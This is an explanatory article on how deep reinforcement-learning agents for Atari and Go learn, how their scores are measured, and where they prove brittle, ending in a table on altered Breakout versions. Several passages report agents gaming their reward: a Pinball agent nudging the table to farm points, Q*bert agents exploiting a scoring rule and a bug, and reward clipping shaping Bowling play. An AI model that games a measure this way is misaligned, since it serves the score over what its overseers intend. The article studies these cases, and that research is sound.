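# Brittleness of deep reinforcement-learning agents in Atari and Go, and what it shows

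## How game-playing agents learn and how they are scored

Deep reinforcement learning trains a many-layered neural network to act in ways that collect more reward. The network acts and receives a score, without being told which move is right, and the training procedure then adjusts its internal weights so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. Over the past decade or so, this method has produced programs that outscore people on a standard set of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and programs that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Some of these programs fail badly when somebody moves a paddle, changes a colour or plays absurdly, though a person would adapt easily. This is usually called brittleness, and researchers disagree about what it shows. Much of the disagreement depends on how the programs learn and what their scores measure.

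### States, actions and rewards

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game, chooses actions and receives a score. The state is the situation the agent faces at each moment. In Breakout, where the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, the state consists of the ball's position and motion, the paddle and the remaining bricks. The actions are the joystick inputs, and the reward is the change in score at each step, which is usually zero. In Go, the state is essentially the board, an action is a move, and the only reward comes at the end, for winning.

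A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training aims at a policy with a high return, meaning the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones marked down:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is set a little below 1. At 0.99, a common choice for Atari, a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned immediately. An agent can therefore pass up a small reward for a larger one soon afterwards, but rewards a few thousand steps away have almost no effect on its choices.

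### The deep Q-network

Modern work on Atari began with the deep Q-network (DQN), a program from the London company DeepMind. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven games, and DeepMind extended it to 49 games in 2015.

DQN's input is the Atari screen, which measures 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. The program turns each image grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the four most recent images, because a single image of Breakout does not show which way the ball is travelling. Layers of small filters scan the stack for visual patterns, a further layer combines these patterns, and the network then produces one output for each joystick action the game allows (between 4 and 18). Each output estimates the return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The standard symbol for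 this estimate is Q(s, a), for state s and action a.

Once the estimates are good, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest estimate. During training, DQN also takes some actions at random so that it keeps running into situations its current policy would avoid. All of its actions are random at first, and one in ten is random after the first million frames.

The hard part is getting good estimates when nobody knows the true returns. Q-learning, an algorithm from the 1980s, handles this by checking each estimate against a slightly later one. Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a, collects reward r and lands in state s′. The target for Q(s, a) is then

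$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

and training shifts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared gap (y − Q(s, a; θ))². Here θ⁻ stands for an older copy of the weights. To put made-up numbers on it: the network rates "left" at 5.0, the agent moves left and breaks a brick worth 1 point, and the best action in the new state has a rating of 4.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5, or about 5.46, so the rating of "left" in that first state should rise a little. Over millions of such corrections, information about rewards travels backwards from the moments when points arrive to the moves that made them possible.

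The network trains on targets that it produces itself, and before 2013 this combination was known for being unstable. Experience replay was the main remedy. DQN stores its last million experiences, each consisting of a state, action, reward and next state, and trains on small random batches of them. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would mean repeating almost the same example many times. Mnih and colleagues also describe a feedback problem. If the network currently favours moving left, its new data will come mostly from the left side of the screen, and its errors there can reinforce themselves. Replay reduces this problem by averaging over data from many past versions of the policy. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN's performance deteriorated severely without it. The 2015 version also computed the targets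 with a separate copy of the network, which it refreshed only every 10,000 updates.

Scores differ enormously between games, so DQN's programmers clipped every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that, with clipping, an agent learns to knock down the pins in Bowling one at a time. Ten strikes in a row bring a human player a single reward of 300, but the agent would receive only 1 for them, so it does better by knocking the pins down separately.

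DQN is a model-free agent with no explicit learned model of the game and no search procedure. It also receives no labels for "ball" or "paddle". Any pattern of pixels that predicts the return works equally well for training, whether or not it corresponds to an object a person would name.

Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of deriving the policy from estimated returns. A3C runs many copies of the game in parallel and makes an action more probable when it turns out better than a second output of the network predicted. PPO limits how far the probabilities can move in a single update, which keeps one unlucky batch of games from ruining the policy. IMPALA runs the game on many machines that send their experience to a central learner, and it corrects for the slightly outdated policy those machines use.

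### The Arcade Learning Environment

Almost all of this work uses the software introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which lets a program play hundreds of Atari 2600 games by receiving the screen and the score and sending back joystick actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) lists the games' merits as variety, difficulty for humans, and freedom from experimenter's bias, since people outside AI research wrote them long before anyone thought of testing agents on them.

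DQN used the same architecture and settings on all its games, but a separate network learned each game from scratch, and nobody expected the network trained on Breakout to play Pong. The claim to generality therefore applies only to the learning method.

Researchers also usually test an agent on the same game it trained on. This would be unacceptable in image recognition, where researchers withhold some pictures during training and measure performance on those to catch a network that has memorised its examples. The Atari benchmark has no withheld levels or colours, and for years few people in the field seem to have thought this odd.

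The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same sequence of joystick actions always produces the same game, and a program can reach a high score by memorising a lucky sequence without looking at the screen. Mnih and colleagues raised this problem against an earlier evolutionary method, whose strategies they thought unlikely to survive random perturbations, and they made DQN take a random action 5 per cent of the time in tests. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposed a stronger safeguard, "sticky actions", in which the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous one. Toromanoff and colleagues set that probability at 25 per cent. By their account, sticky actions badly hurt an algorithm that exploited the determinism but left DQN largely unharmed. DQN therefore does respond to the screen, but this test only introduces small disturbances into a familiar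 game, and an agent can pass it without being able to cope with a game that looks different.

### Scores on a human scale

Raw scores do not compare across games: 20 is nearly perfect in Pong and negligible in Seaquest. The field therefore reports a human-normalised score, on which random play is 0 and a reference human is 100 per cent:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

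*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints DQN's 2015 results. On Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2. Dividing DQN's lead over random play (399.5 points) by the human's (30.1 points) gives a score of 1,327 per cent. In the same table, DQN scored 6 per cent on Frostbite and zero on Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which it never found a reward. DeepMind counted anything above 75 per cent as human-level, and DQN exceeded that threshold on 29 of the 49 games. It trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play.

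The human in the formula was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours and then played episodes of at most five minutes. The tester's scores are a reasonable yardstick for whether an agent has learned to play, but they are very low as a measure of human ability. In Boxing, where the maximum is 100, the tester averaged 4.3. A second set of human scores, also in use for years, differs substantially from the first. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the second set, in which the Boxing score is 12.1 and the score for Seaquest, a submarine game, is about twice as high as in the first set.

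Toromanoff and colleagues argued that claims of superhuman play on this basis are misleading, and proposed comparing agents with world records instead. They found registered records for 58 games. By the usual formula, the median record was about 4,400 per cent of the standard human score. When they set the world record at 100 per cent, their best agent, Rainbow-IQN, an improved descendant of DQN, had a median score of 3.1 per cent. *GDI* (2021) made the same criticism two years later.

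How good DQN's 2015 scores look depends strongly on which of the three references is used. The human score is in brackets in each case.

| Game | DQN's score | Human tester, 2015 | Second set of human scores | World record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 401.2 | 1,327% (31.8) | 1,387% (30.5) | 46% (864) |
| Boxing | 71.8 | 1,707% (4.3) | 598% (12.1) | 72% (100) |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 26% (20,182) | 12% (42,054.7) | 0.5% (999,999) |

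The comparison with human records is somewhat unfair to DQN, because people set many of them over hours of play, while DQN's test games stopped after five minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues show that in some easy games the score grows with the time allowed. Still, "superhuman on Atari" has usually meant scoring better than one person with two hours' practice.

In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) presented the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games then in common use. Earlier agents had done very well on most games but failed outright on a few. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, exceeded the human score on 51. The remaining games were mainly ones where the first reward is hundreds of actions away, or where mistakes affect the score only at the end. Skiing, for example, adds a penalty for every missed gate to the final time.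 Agent57 trains a family of 32 policies, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and gives the exploratory ones an extra internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A controller learns which policy scores best in each game.

Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Later agents need far fewer frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that its agent scored about 41,000 on Alien after 200 million frames, compared with about 3,100 for Agent57 after a billion. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledged that the human baseline may underestimate what people can do, and that all current algorithms remained far from optimal play in some games.

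### The rules of Go

Go doesn't need such a scale because one of the two players wins each game. Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the stones do not move afterwards. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

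An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with one eye can still be captured, since the opponent can fill every outside liberty and then play inside the eye. Two separate eyes make a group safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and filling either one alone would be suicide. Much of Go consists of working out whether a group can make two eyes before the opponent surrounds it. Stones that cannot escape capture count as dead even while they stay on the board.

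The ko rule forbids a player from recapturing immediately if that would restore the previous position. Without this rule, two players could keep recapturing forever. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus for moving second, called komi, which is typically 7.5 points. Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Computer programs often play under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a compact formal version of Go without this agreement. Any stone still on the board counts as alive, so a player gets credit for killing a stone only by capturing it. When two people of unequal strength play, the weaker one often takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, typically two to nine, called handicap stones.

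### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo

For decades, computers could not beat the best Go players because there were too many continuations to examine and no simple way to tell who was ahead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used neural networks for both problems. In their program, AlphaGo, a policy network proposes promising moves and a value network judges positions. AlphaGo learned first from games between human experts and then from games against copies of itself (self-play). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Specialists had expected that to take at least another ten years, according to Plaat (2026) in *Learning to Play*.

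DeepMind's next programs no longer trained on human games. AlphaZero, which also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi, started with random play and learned only from games against itself. Its Go training took the equivalent of about 41 years of computing on one of Google's specialised chips. KataGo, a similar program that needed less computing and has published code, matters most for research on brittleness. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that it reached a superhuman level after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Its network has a policy output, which assigns a probability to every legal move, and a value output, which predicts who will win. Besides the board position, Wu gives the network some hand-coded features, including which stones have only one, two or three liberties left.

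Before each move KataGo looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and works down the tree, at every branch choosing the move c with the highest value of

$$\text{PUCT} = V_c + k\, P_c\, \frac{\sqrt{T}}{1 + n_c}$$

until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, the search adds it, and the result goes into the averages for every move along the path. V_c is the average predicted outcome of everything examined so far beneath move c, P_c is the probability the policy output gave the move, n_c counts how often the search has gone that way, and T is the total of those counts over all the moves at that branch. The constant k is 1.1 in KataGo. The first term favours moves that have looked good. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy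 output recommends and the search has so far neglected, and it shrinks as the visits accumulate.

The usual measure of search is the number of visits, meaning the positions a program examines before each move. Wu's test matches used 1,600 visits per move. This kind of search is highly selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second in chess, compared with 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish.

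The selectivity depends on P_c. If the policy output gives a move a probability of one in a thousand, the move's bonus is 0.011 after 100 visits to the position and still only 0.11 after 10,000. The search may therefore barely explore the move, and the program can miss it even if it is decisive and the search is extensive. More search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but the network also guides the search and provides every evaluation used in it.

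Self-play then turns the search into a teacher. KataGo plays both sides of a game, and for each recorded position it stores how the search distributed its visits and who eventually won. Leaving out some of Wu's additional terms, training reduces

$$\text{loss} = -\alpha \log q \; - \; \sum_m v_m \log p_m \; + \; \beta\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here q is the probability that the value output gave to the actual result, p_m is the policy output's probability for move m, v_m is the share of the search's visits that went to that move, and α and β are fixed constants. The first term pulls the predicted result towards the actual one, the second pulls the policy output towards the search's distribution over moves, and the last discourages large network weights θ. Since a search usually finds better moves than the policy output would alone, imitating it improves the policy, and the next round of searches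 starts from that stronger policy. In the main run, a new version of the network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 games against it.

KataGo played all 4.2 million of its training games against itself. Wu varied the games by changing the board size and some of the rules, and by giving about a quarter of the turns a full search, with random noise added to the policy probabilities for the first move. A kind of position that neither side ever steers towards will still be rare in the data, and nothing in the loss rewards the network for judging it correctly.

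KataGo is still extremely strong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calls it the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The paper notes that KataGo had beaten ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top thirty.

### Brittleness and low skill

Brittleness here means a large loss of performance after a change that leaves the task as easy, or nearly as easy, for a person. Researchers usually look for it with a zero-shot test, in which they change the game and measure a trained agent's score without further training.

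An agent is brittle if it plays well but does much worse after a change that affects people much less. Showing this requires comparing the agent's scores before and after the change, and people's scores before and after it. DQN's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge shows low skill rather than brittleness, because the agent had no performance to lose. If doubling the speed of the ball in Breakout makes the agent's score collapse, people's scores may well collapse too, which would mean the game has become harder. Researchers often measure only the agent's scores and assume that people's would hold up. That assumption is fairly safe when the change is a new background colour, but less safe when it alters the timing or the layout.

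*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives an early example of how small a change can make an agent fail. It includes scores for DQN when games began from positions taken from human play instead of the normal opening, with the same rules, graphics and controls. On Breakout, DQN's score dropped only slightly, from 1,327 to 1,149 per cent of the human level. On Asterix, it fell from 70 per cent to slightly below zero, which is worse than random play. On Assault, it rose from 246 to 685 per cent, so an unfamiliar starting point does not always hurt. An average over many games would have hidden the collapse on Asterix.

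In Go, an opponent can change the situation a program faces by playing unusual moves, so the rules can stay the same. A program that beats professionals but loses to moves a decent amateur could refute is brittle in the same sense. The best-known example is KataGo's trouble with chains of stones that close into a ring.

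## Reports of unfamiliar play in Atari and Go

Most of the early evidence about how these agents play comes from single cases that someone noticed and described. A tactic no person would choose may be good play, an exploit of a fault in the game, or a mistake, and spectators often could not tell which while watching.

### The tunnel in Breakout

The most famous Atari example is an effective tactic in Breakout. After long training, an agent clears the bricks along one side of the wall until the ball can slip through the gap. The ball then bounces between the top of the screen and the back of the wall, breaking many bricks before it returns to the paddle. DeepMind observed this in its 2015 work on DQN. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, call it a very efficient strategy that human players also use. The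 tactic is therefore familiar to people, but the network found it using only the pixels and the score.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined how the tactic develops. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output f(x) for a screen x and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it up until every pixel p has a share R_p:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to show how much each pixel contributed to a Breakout agent's output. In six training runs, they compared the average contribution of pixels in the ball, the paddle and the tunnel with the average over the whole screen. The agent first learned to control the ball. The paddle's contribution grew as the agent learned to aim, and late in training the corners of the playing field, where the tunnels go, became prominent. They interpret this progression as strategic behaviour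 unfolding.

The heatmaps don't quite establish that the agent has the idea of getting behind the wall. Every brick earns points, so an agent will sometimes open a gap by accident and soon score many more. Q-learning would then teach it to aim at the corner, and the corner would light up in the heatmap, whether or not anything in the network corresponds to that idea. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, has denied that the agent has any such idea.

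### Exploits in Pinball and Q*bert

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that scores far above the human level in Atari's version of pinball. Its heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers, the levers a player normally uses to keep the ball in play. Watching the games, the researchers saw that the agent steers the ball entirely by nudging the table. It moves the ball into a scoring switch four times to activate a multiplier, then keeps the ball passing back and forth over a switch for as long as the game lasts. A real machine "tilts" after a few strong shoves and ends the player's turn. The Atari game also has a tilt mechanism, but the agent stays below its threshold.

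This strange play exploits a fault in the game, or at least a simulation that allows much more nudging than a real pinball table would. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that it is rational if only the score matters. They predict that the agent will do well until the game is updated to prevent excessive nudging.

They discuss the Pinball agent alongside "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Their main example is an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner of the photograph, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. The tag is a shortcut because it predicts the right answer in training but has nothing to do with what makes an animal a horse. Nudging,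 by contrast, does produce the points. The Pinball agent has learned how to score, but the score is a bad measure of what people mean by playing pinball.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, came across an outright bug. They trained their agents with evolution strategies. The training program repeatedly makes 798 variants of a network by adding random noise to all 1.7 million weights, has each variant play a game, and shifts the network's weights towards a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring variants. Unlike DQN, this method uses only the final score of each game and does not estimate the value of single actions. The network has almost the same structure as DQN's.

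In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies, and completing the pyramid leads to the next level. One agent gathered some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until the enemy chasing it was right beside it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the cycle. This relies on a scoring rule rather than a bug, though the rule's designers probably did not expect anyone to use it that way.

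Another Q\*bert agent finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons unknown to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the game did not advance to the second level, the platforms started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points within the time limit.

The trick was unreliable. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in a random wait of up to 30 steps at the start. It averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, and no single game's score was close to that average. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The researchers' best Breakout agent, which also made a hole in the wall, was inconsistent too. It averaged 106 points with a standard deviation of 158 and lost some games almost at once.

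Other agents in *Back to Basics* played badly. In Seaquest, most training runs produced a submarine that dived to the bottom and fired left and right until its oxygen ran out. In Alien, the best agent picked up an item that makes the player invincible and went to where enemies appear, to collect points for each new one. The strategy was good, but the agent did not react when the invincibility ended. Unlike DQN's programmers, Chrabaszcz and colleagues had not clipped the rewards, and they think this is why their agents concentrated on valuable targets, sometimes at the expense of the game's main aim.

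These cases are weak evidence of how often DQN or its descendants would find the same exploits, because the training method is different. But they show that the exploits exist in the games, and any method that searches hard enough for points might find them.

### Move 37

A Go program has no such loophole because it is rewarded only for winning. Strange moves in Go are therefore either good or bad, though finding out which can take a long time.

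AlphaGo made the most famous of these unfamiliar moves on 10 March 2016, playing Black in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. On move 37, it left a group of stones on the lower half of the board and played elsewhere, just beneath a single white stone. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Cade Metz, who reported for *Wired* that the commentators could not begin to judge the move. Fan Hui, the European champion, said, "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move."

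In its summary of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* attributes this figure to AlphaGo's calculation. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts, so the number is presumably a network's estimate and not a count from game records. It measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was.

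AlphaGo won the game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but that it proved decisive because the stone was in exactly the right position about a hundred moves later. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) gives a less dramatic picture, based on a KataGo analysis of the whole game with 500 visits per position. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning began at about 40 per cent, since White had the 7.5-point komi, and the largest increase came at move 50. White plays the even-numbered moves, so the increase probably reflects a mistake by Lee.

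Move 37 could still have been exceptional, because KataGo's estimate does not rise after a brilliant move if it already assumed that move would be played. The move was strange and, as far as anyone can tell, sound, but KataGo's evaluation does not support the claim that the move decided the game.

### Move 78

Three days later AlphaGo lost the fourth game. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half. Then Lee played move 78, which commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79. It resigned after 180 moves. Google gave Lee's move a 1-in-10,000 chance, the same as move 37.

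The selectivity of tree search may partly explain the loss. If AlphaGo's policy network gave move 78 a very low probability, AlphaGo would have chosen its earlier moves without accounting for the danger. This cannot explain move 79, because Lee's stone was already on the board by then. AlphaGo probably also misjudged the positions that followed.

AlphaGo's reply was strange and wrong, but it is weak evidence of brittleness. Lee had found a move that hardly any other player would have considered, in a position that was difficult for people too, so the loss does not necessarily mean that AlphaGo had a weakness that people lack.

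In the fifth game AlphaGo made another odd move, number 48, which one professional commentator compared to the mistake in game four. Hassabis wrote that day that it had looked like a mistake but might have been a creative and effective new move. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, but the win does not show whether move 48 was a mistake, since a player can win despite a bad move.

### Giving away points when ahead

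Go programs that are winning often give up points because they maximise their chance of winning, not their margin. These moves can look careless to a person. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that AlphaGo's value network predicts the probability that a position leads to a win.

Suppose a program is ahead late in the game and has two candidate moves. The numbers here are made up.

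| Move | Chance of winning | Result if it wins | Result if it loses | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | +1.5 points | −0.5 points | +1.48 |
| Ambitious | 95% | +20.5 points | −10.5 points | +18.95 |

A program that maximises its chance of winning rather than its margin chooses the safe move over the ambitious one. It gives up more than 17 points on average to gain four percentage points of winning probability. Anyone who only wants to win should do the same. When several moves all have an estimated chance of winning close to 100 per cent, the program's objective barely distinguishes between them, even if some keep more points, so its choice can look arbitrary.

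Cerioli and colleagues show that counting lost points can badly misrepresent how well a program plays. They compared 200 games played by professionals since 2016 with 200 games between programs at open computer tournaments, where the programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength. They counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate. The programs erred on 21.0 per cent of their moves and the professionals on 5.0 per cent. Besides giving away points in won games, the programs often played on in hopeless positions, where a professional would have resigned, and invaded territory that was already secure. Maximising the chance of winning rather than the margin may be partly responsible for this too, because when every move almost certainly loses, the programs' estimates hardly distinguish a sensible defence from a desperate attack.

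The researchers then discarded everything after either side's chance of winning first passed 90 per cent. This reversed the comparison, with error rates of 2.1 per cent for the programs and 4.4 per cent for the professionals.

That comparison is slightly biased towards the programs. Their games leave the balanced range early, so their average comes largely from opening moves, and professionals also make almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that using KataGo as the judge may also favour programs built like it. Still, the professionals' error rate rises to 5–10 per cent in the middle game, while the programs' rate stays low throughout. Most of the apparent carelessness therefore comes from games that one side has practically won already.

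### What professionals learned from the programs

Professional players soon began to study with Go programs. People would have gained little by imitating the programs' unfamiliar moves if those moves had worked only for a machine that could follow them up with an enormous search.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For each position KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the person had played. The quality of a human move is then

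$$\text{quality} = 100 - (w_{\text{KataGo}} - w_{\text{human}})$$

where both chances w are in per cent. If KataGo's move wins 52 per cent of the time and the player's 50, the player's move scores 98. Average quality changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016–17.

Shin and colleagues measured novelty by how early a game first departs from every earlier recorded game. This point normally moves later as the records grow, but after 2016–17 it suddenly moved earlier. The novel moves also got better. Before the strong programs arrived, they were on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by about 0.60 points and the novel ones by about 1.11, so the gap almost closed.

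Memorising the programs' moves does not seem to fully explain the improvement in human play. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60 per cent. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time 99 per cent of games have reached a position with no precedent. Novelty still rose when Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records before 2016, so that a copied move would no longer count as new. They leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

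*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that offers better evidence that the programs themselves were responsible. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The quality scores are biased, however, because KataGo assigns them and people who train with similar programs will tend to play moves it rates highly. If KataGo misjudges some kind of position, a player who has learned the same misjudgement still scores well.

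Professional Go players' openings became more novel but not more varied. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first eight moves professionals play in a corner of the board. The most common pattern after 2017 had been almost absent before and soon accounted for 18.7 per cent of cases. The share of the four most popular patterns rose from between 8 and 13 per cent to as much as 37 per cent. Players, especially the strongest, had left the old patterns and converged on a few new ones.

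Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studies 118,348 games between people since 1600. In the first two moves of these games, the programs caused a sharp change in 2018 that ended within a few years and produced no new family of openings. Openings changed much more in the early 20th century. Programs that learned without any human games mostly ended up with openings people already played, which suggests that human players had got a good deal right over the centuries. Choi and colleagues found changes a few moves later, in details that Beheim's measure does not capture.

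Cerioli and colleagues looked beyond the opening and asked how much unresolved complexity players allow on the board. They treat a position as a network whose nodes are groups of stones and areas that neither side controls yet. To find the links, they add a stone at random and record the shifts Δ in KataGo's forecast of who will own each node. After several repetitions, the link between nodes i and j has the weight

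$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

Here d is the distance between the two nodes, L₀ is a length that shrinks as the board fills, and the bar denotes an average over the repetitions. The factors E depend on liberties and on the size of the contested area. The "tension" of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these weights. It is high when many parts of the board depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several fights.

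In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since. It is now close to the level in games played by Leela Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo. Better play alone would not explain the rise, because tension is lower among higher-ranked players. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people learned from the programs to leave more of the board unsettled, where earlier professionals would have simplified.

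The timing only partly fits, because the rise began eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. But according to Plaat, computer Go had stayed at a strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo, so professionals would have had little to learn from it in 2008. Beheim finds that openings had been changing faster since the internet arrived, and the internet may better explain the early part of the rise. The programs remain the obvious explanation for the peak after 2016.

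Together, these studies give better evidence than any single game could that the programs' unfamiliar moves were sound. DeepMind later tried teaching more directly in chess, by showing grandmasters concepts it had extracted from AlphaZero.

### Frequency and cause

People tend to write up striking games and rarely publish videos of an agent playing Q\*bert normally. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made three training runs for each game at their main settings, and the scores suggest that one of the three on Q\*bert found the bug. Three runs are too few to estimate how common such exploits are, even for that one training method. Moves 37 and 78 both come from a single five-game match. The 40 per cent of professional moves that match KataGo's choice get little attention, but they matter just as much for judging how unfamiliar the programs' play is.

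A case report also doesn't establish why the agent played as it did. An agent that tunnels through the wall in Breakout may have learned something general about getting the ball behind the bricks, or it may have learned which shots score well when the pixels near one corner look a certain way. Both would look the same in the normal game. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the game, for instance by opening a gap in a different part of the wall, and see whether the agent aims for the new gap.

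## Tests on altered Atari games

Testing an agent on a changed game without retraining it can show what its high score depends on. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts these changes by what they affect, such as the starting position, how objects move, the image the agent receives or the reward. A failure means something different in each case. An agent that fails when lines are added to the background may have trouble reading the image, while one that fails when enemies take new routes may have memorized the old ones.

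### Memorised games

Because the Atari emulator is deterministic, a program can memorize a whole game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes one such program, the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried in a tree, along with the rewards, and replays the best one found so far. It occasionally takes a random action to look for a better sequence. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

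Sticky actions disrupt the memorised sequences that the Brute relies on. With a 25 per cent chance at each step that the previous action is repeated, a sequence with 20 changes of direction has a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, of running exactly on time. After 50 million frames of training, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on Asterix without sticky actions and 308 with them, while DQN averaged 3,501 and 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN stayed at about 680. DQN had also trained with sticky actions, so these scores don't show how a trained agent copes with a change it did not see in training.

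Other kinds of randomness work less well. DeepMind started its test games with a random number of idle steps, but the game is deterministic after that, so a program like the Brute can still do well. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the idle steps have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones stops memorisation, but it can ruin good play. One wrong hop in Q\*bert may throw the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before it reaches the edge, and the unwanted movement will probably stop in time.

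### A moved paddle and other changes to Breakout

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an A3C agent on the standard layout of Breakout and then tested it on four others, using their own versions of the game. In one, the paddle sits a few pixels higher. Another has a wall in the middle of the screen, so the player must aim around it. In the third, "random target", a group of bricks vanishes when the ball hits it and reappears somewhere else. The fourth, "juggling", has no bricks, and the player must keep three balls in play.

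Kansky and colleagues compared A3C with their own program, the Schema Network, which receives a list of objects instead of an image. It learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens to a ball next to a paddle. Each rule φ applies when all its conditions hold. The program predicts that an object will have property i at the next step if at least one rule says so, or if the object has the property already and no rule predicts a change (Λ):

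$$\alpha'_i = \phi_1 \lor \phi_2 \lor \dots \lor \phi_Q \lor \Lambda_i$$

To choose its actions, the program looks for a reward it can reach and works backwards to the moves that lead there.

| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Paddle moved up | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
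| Random target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

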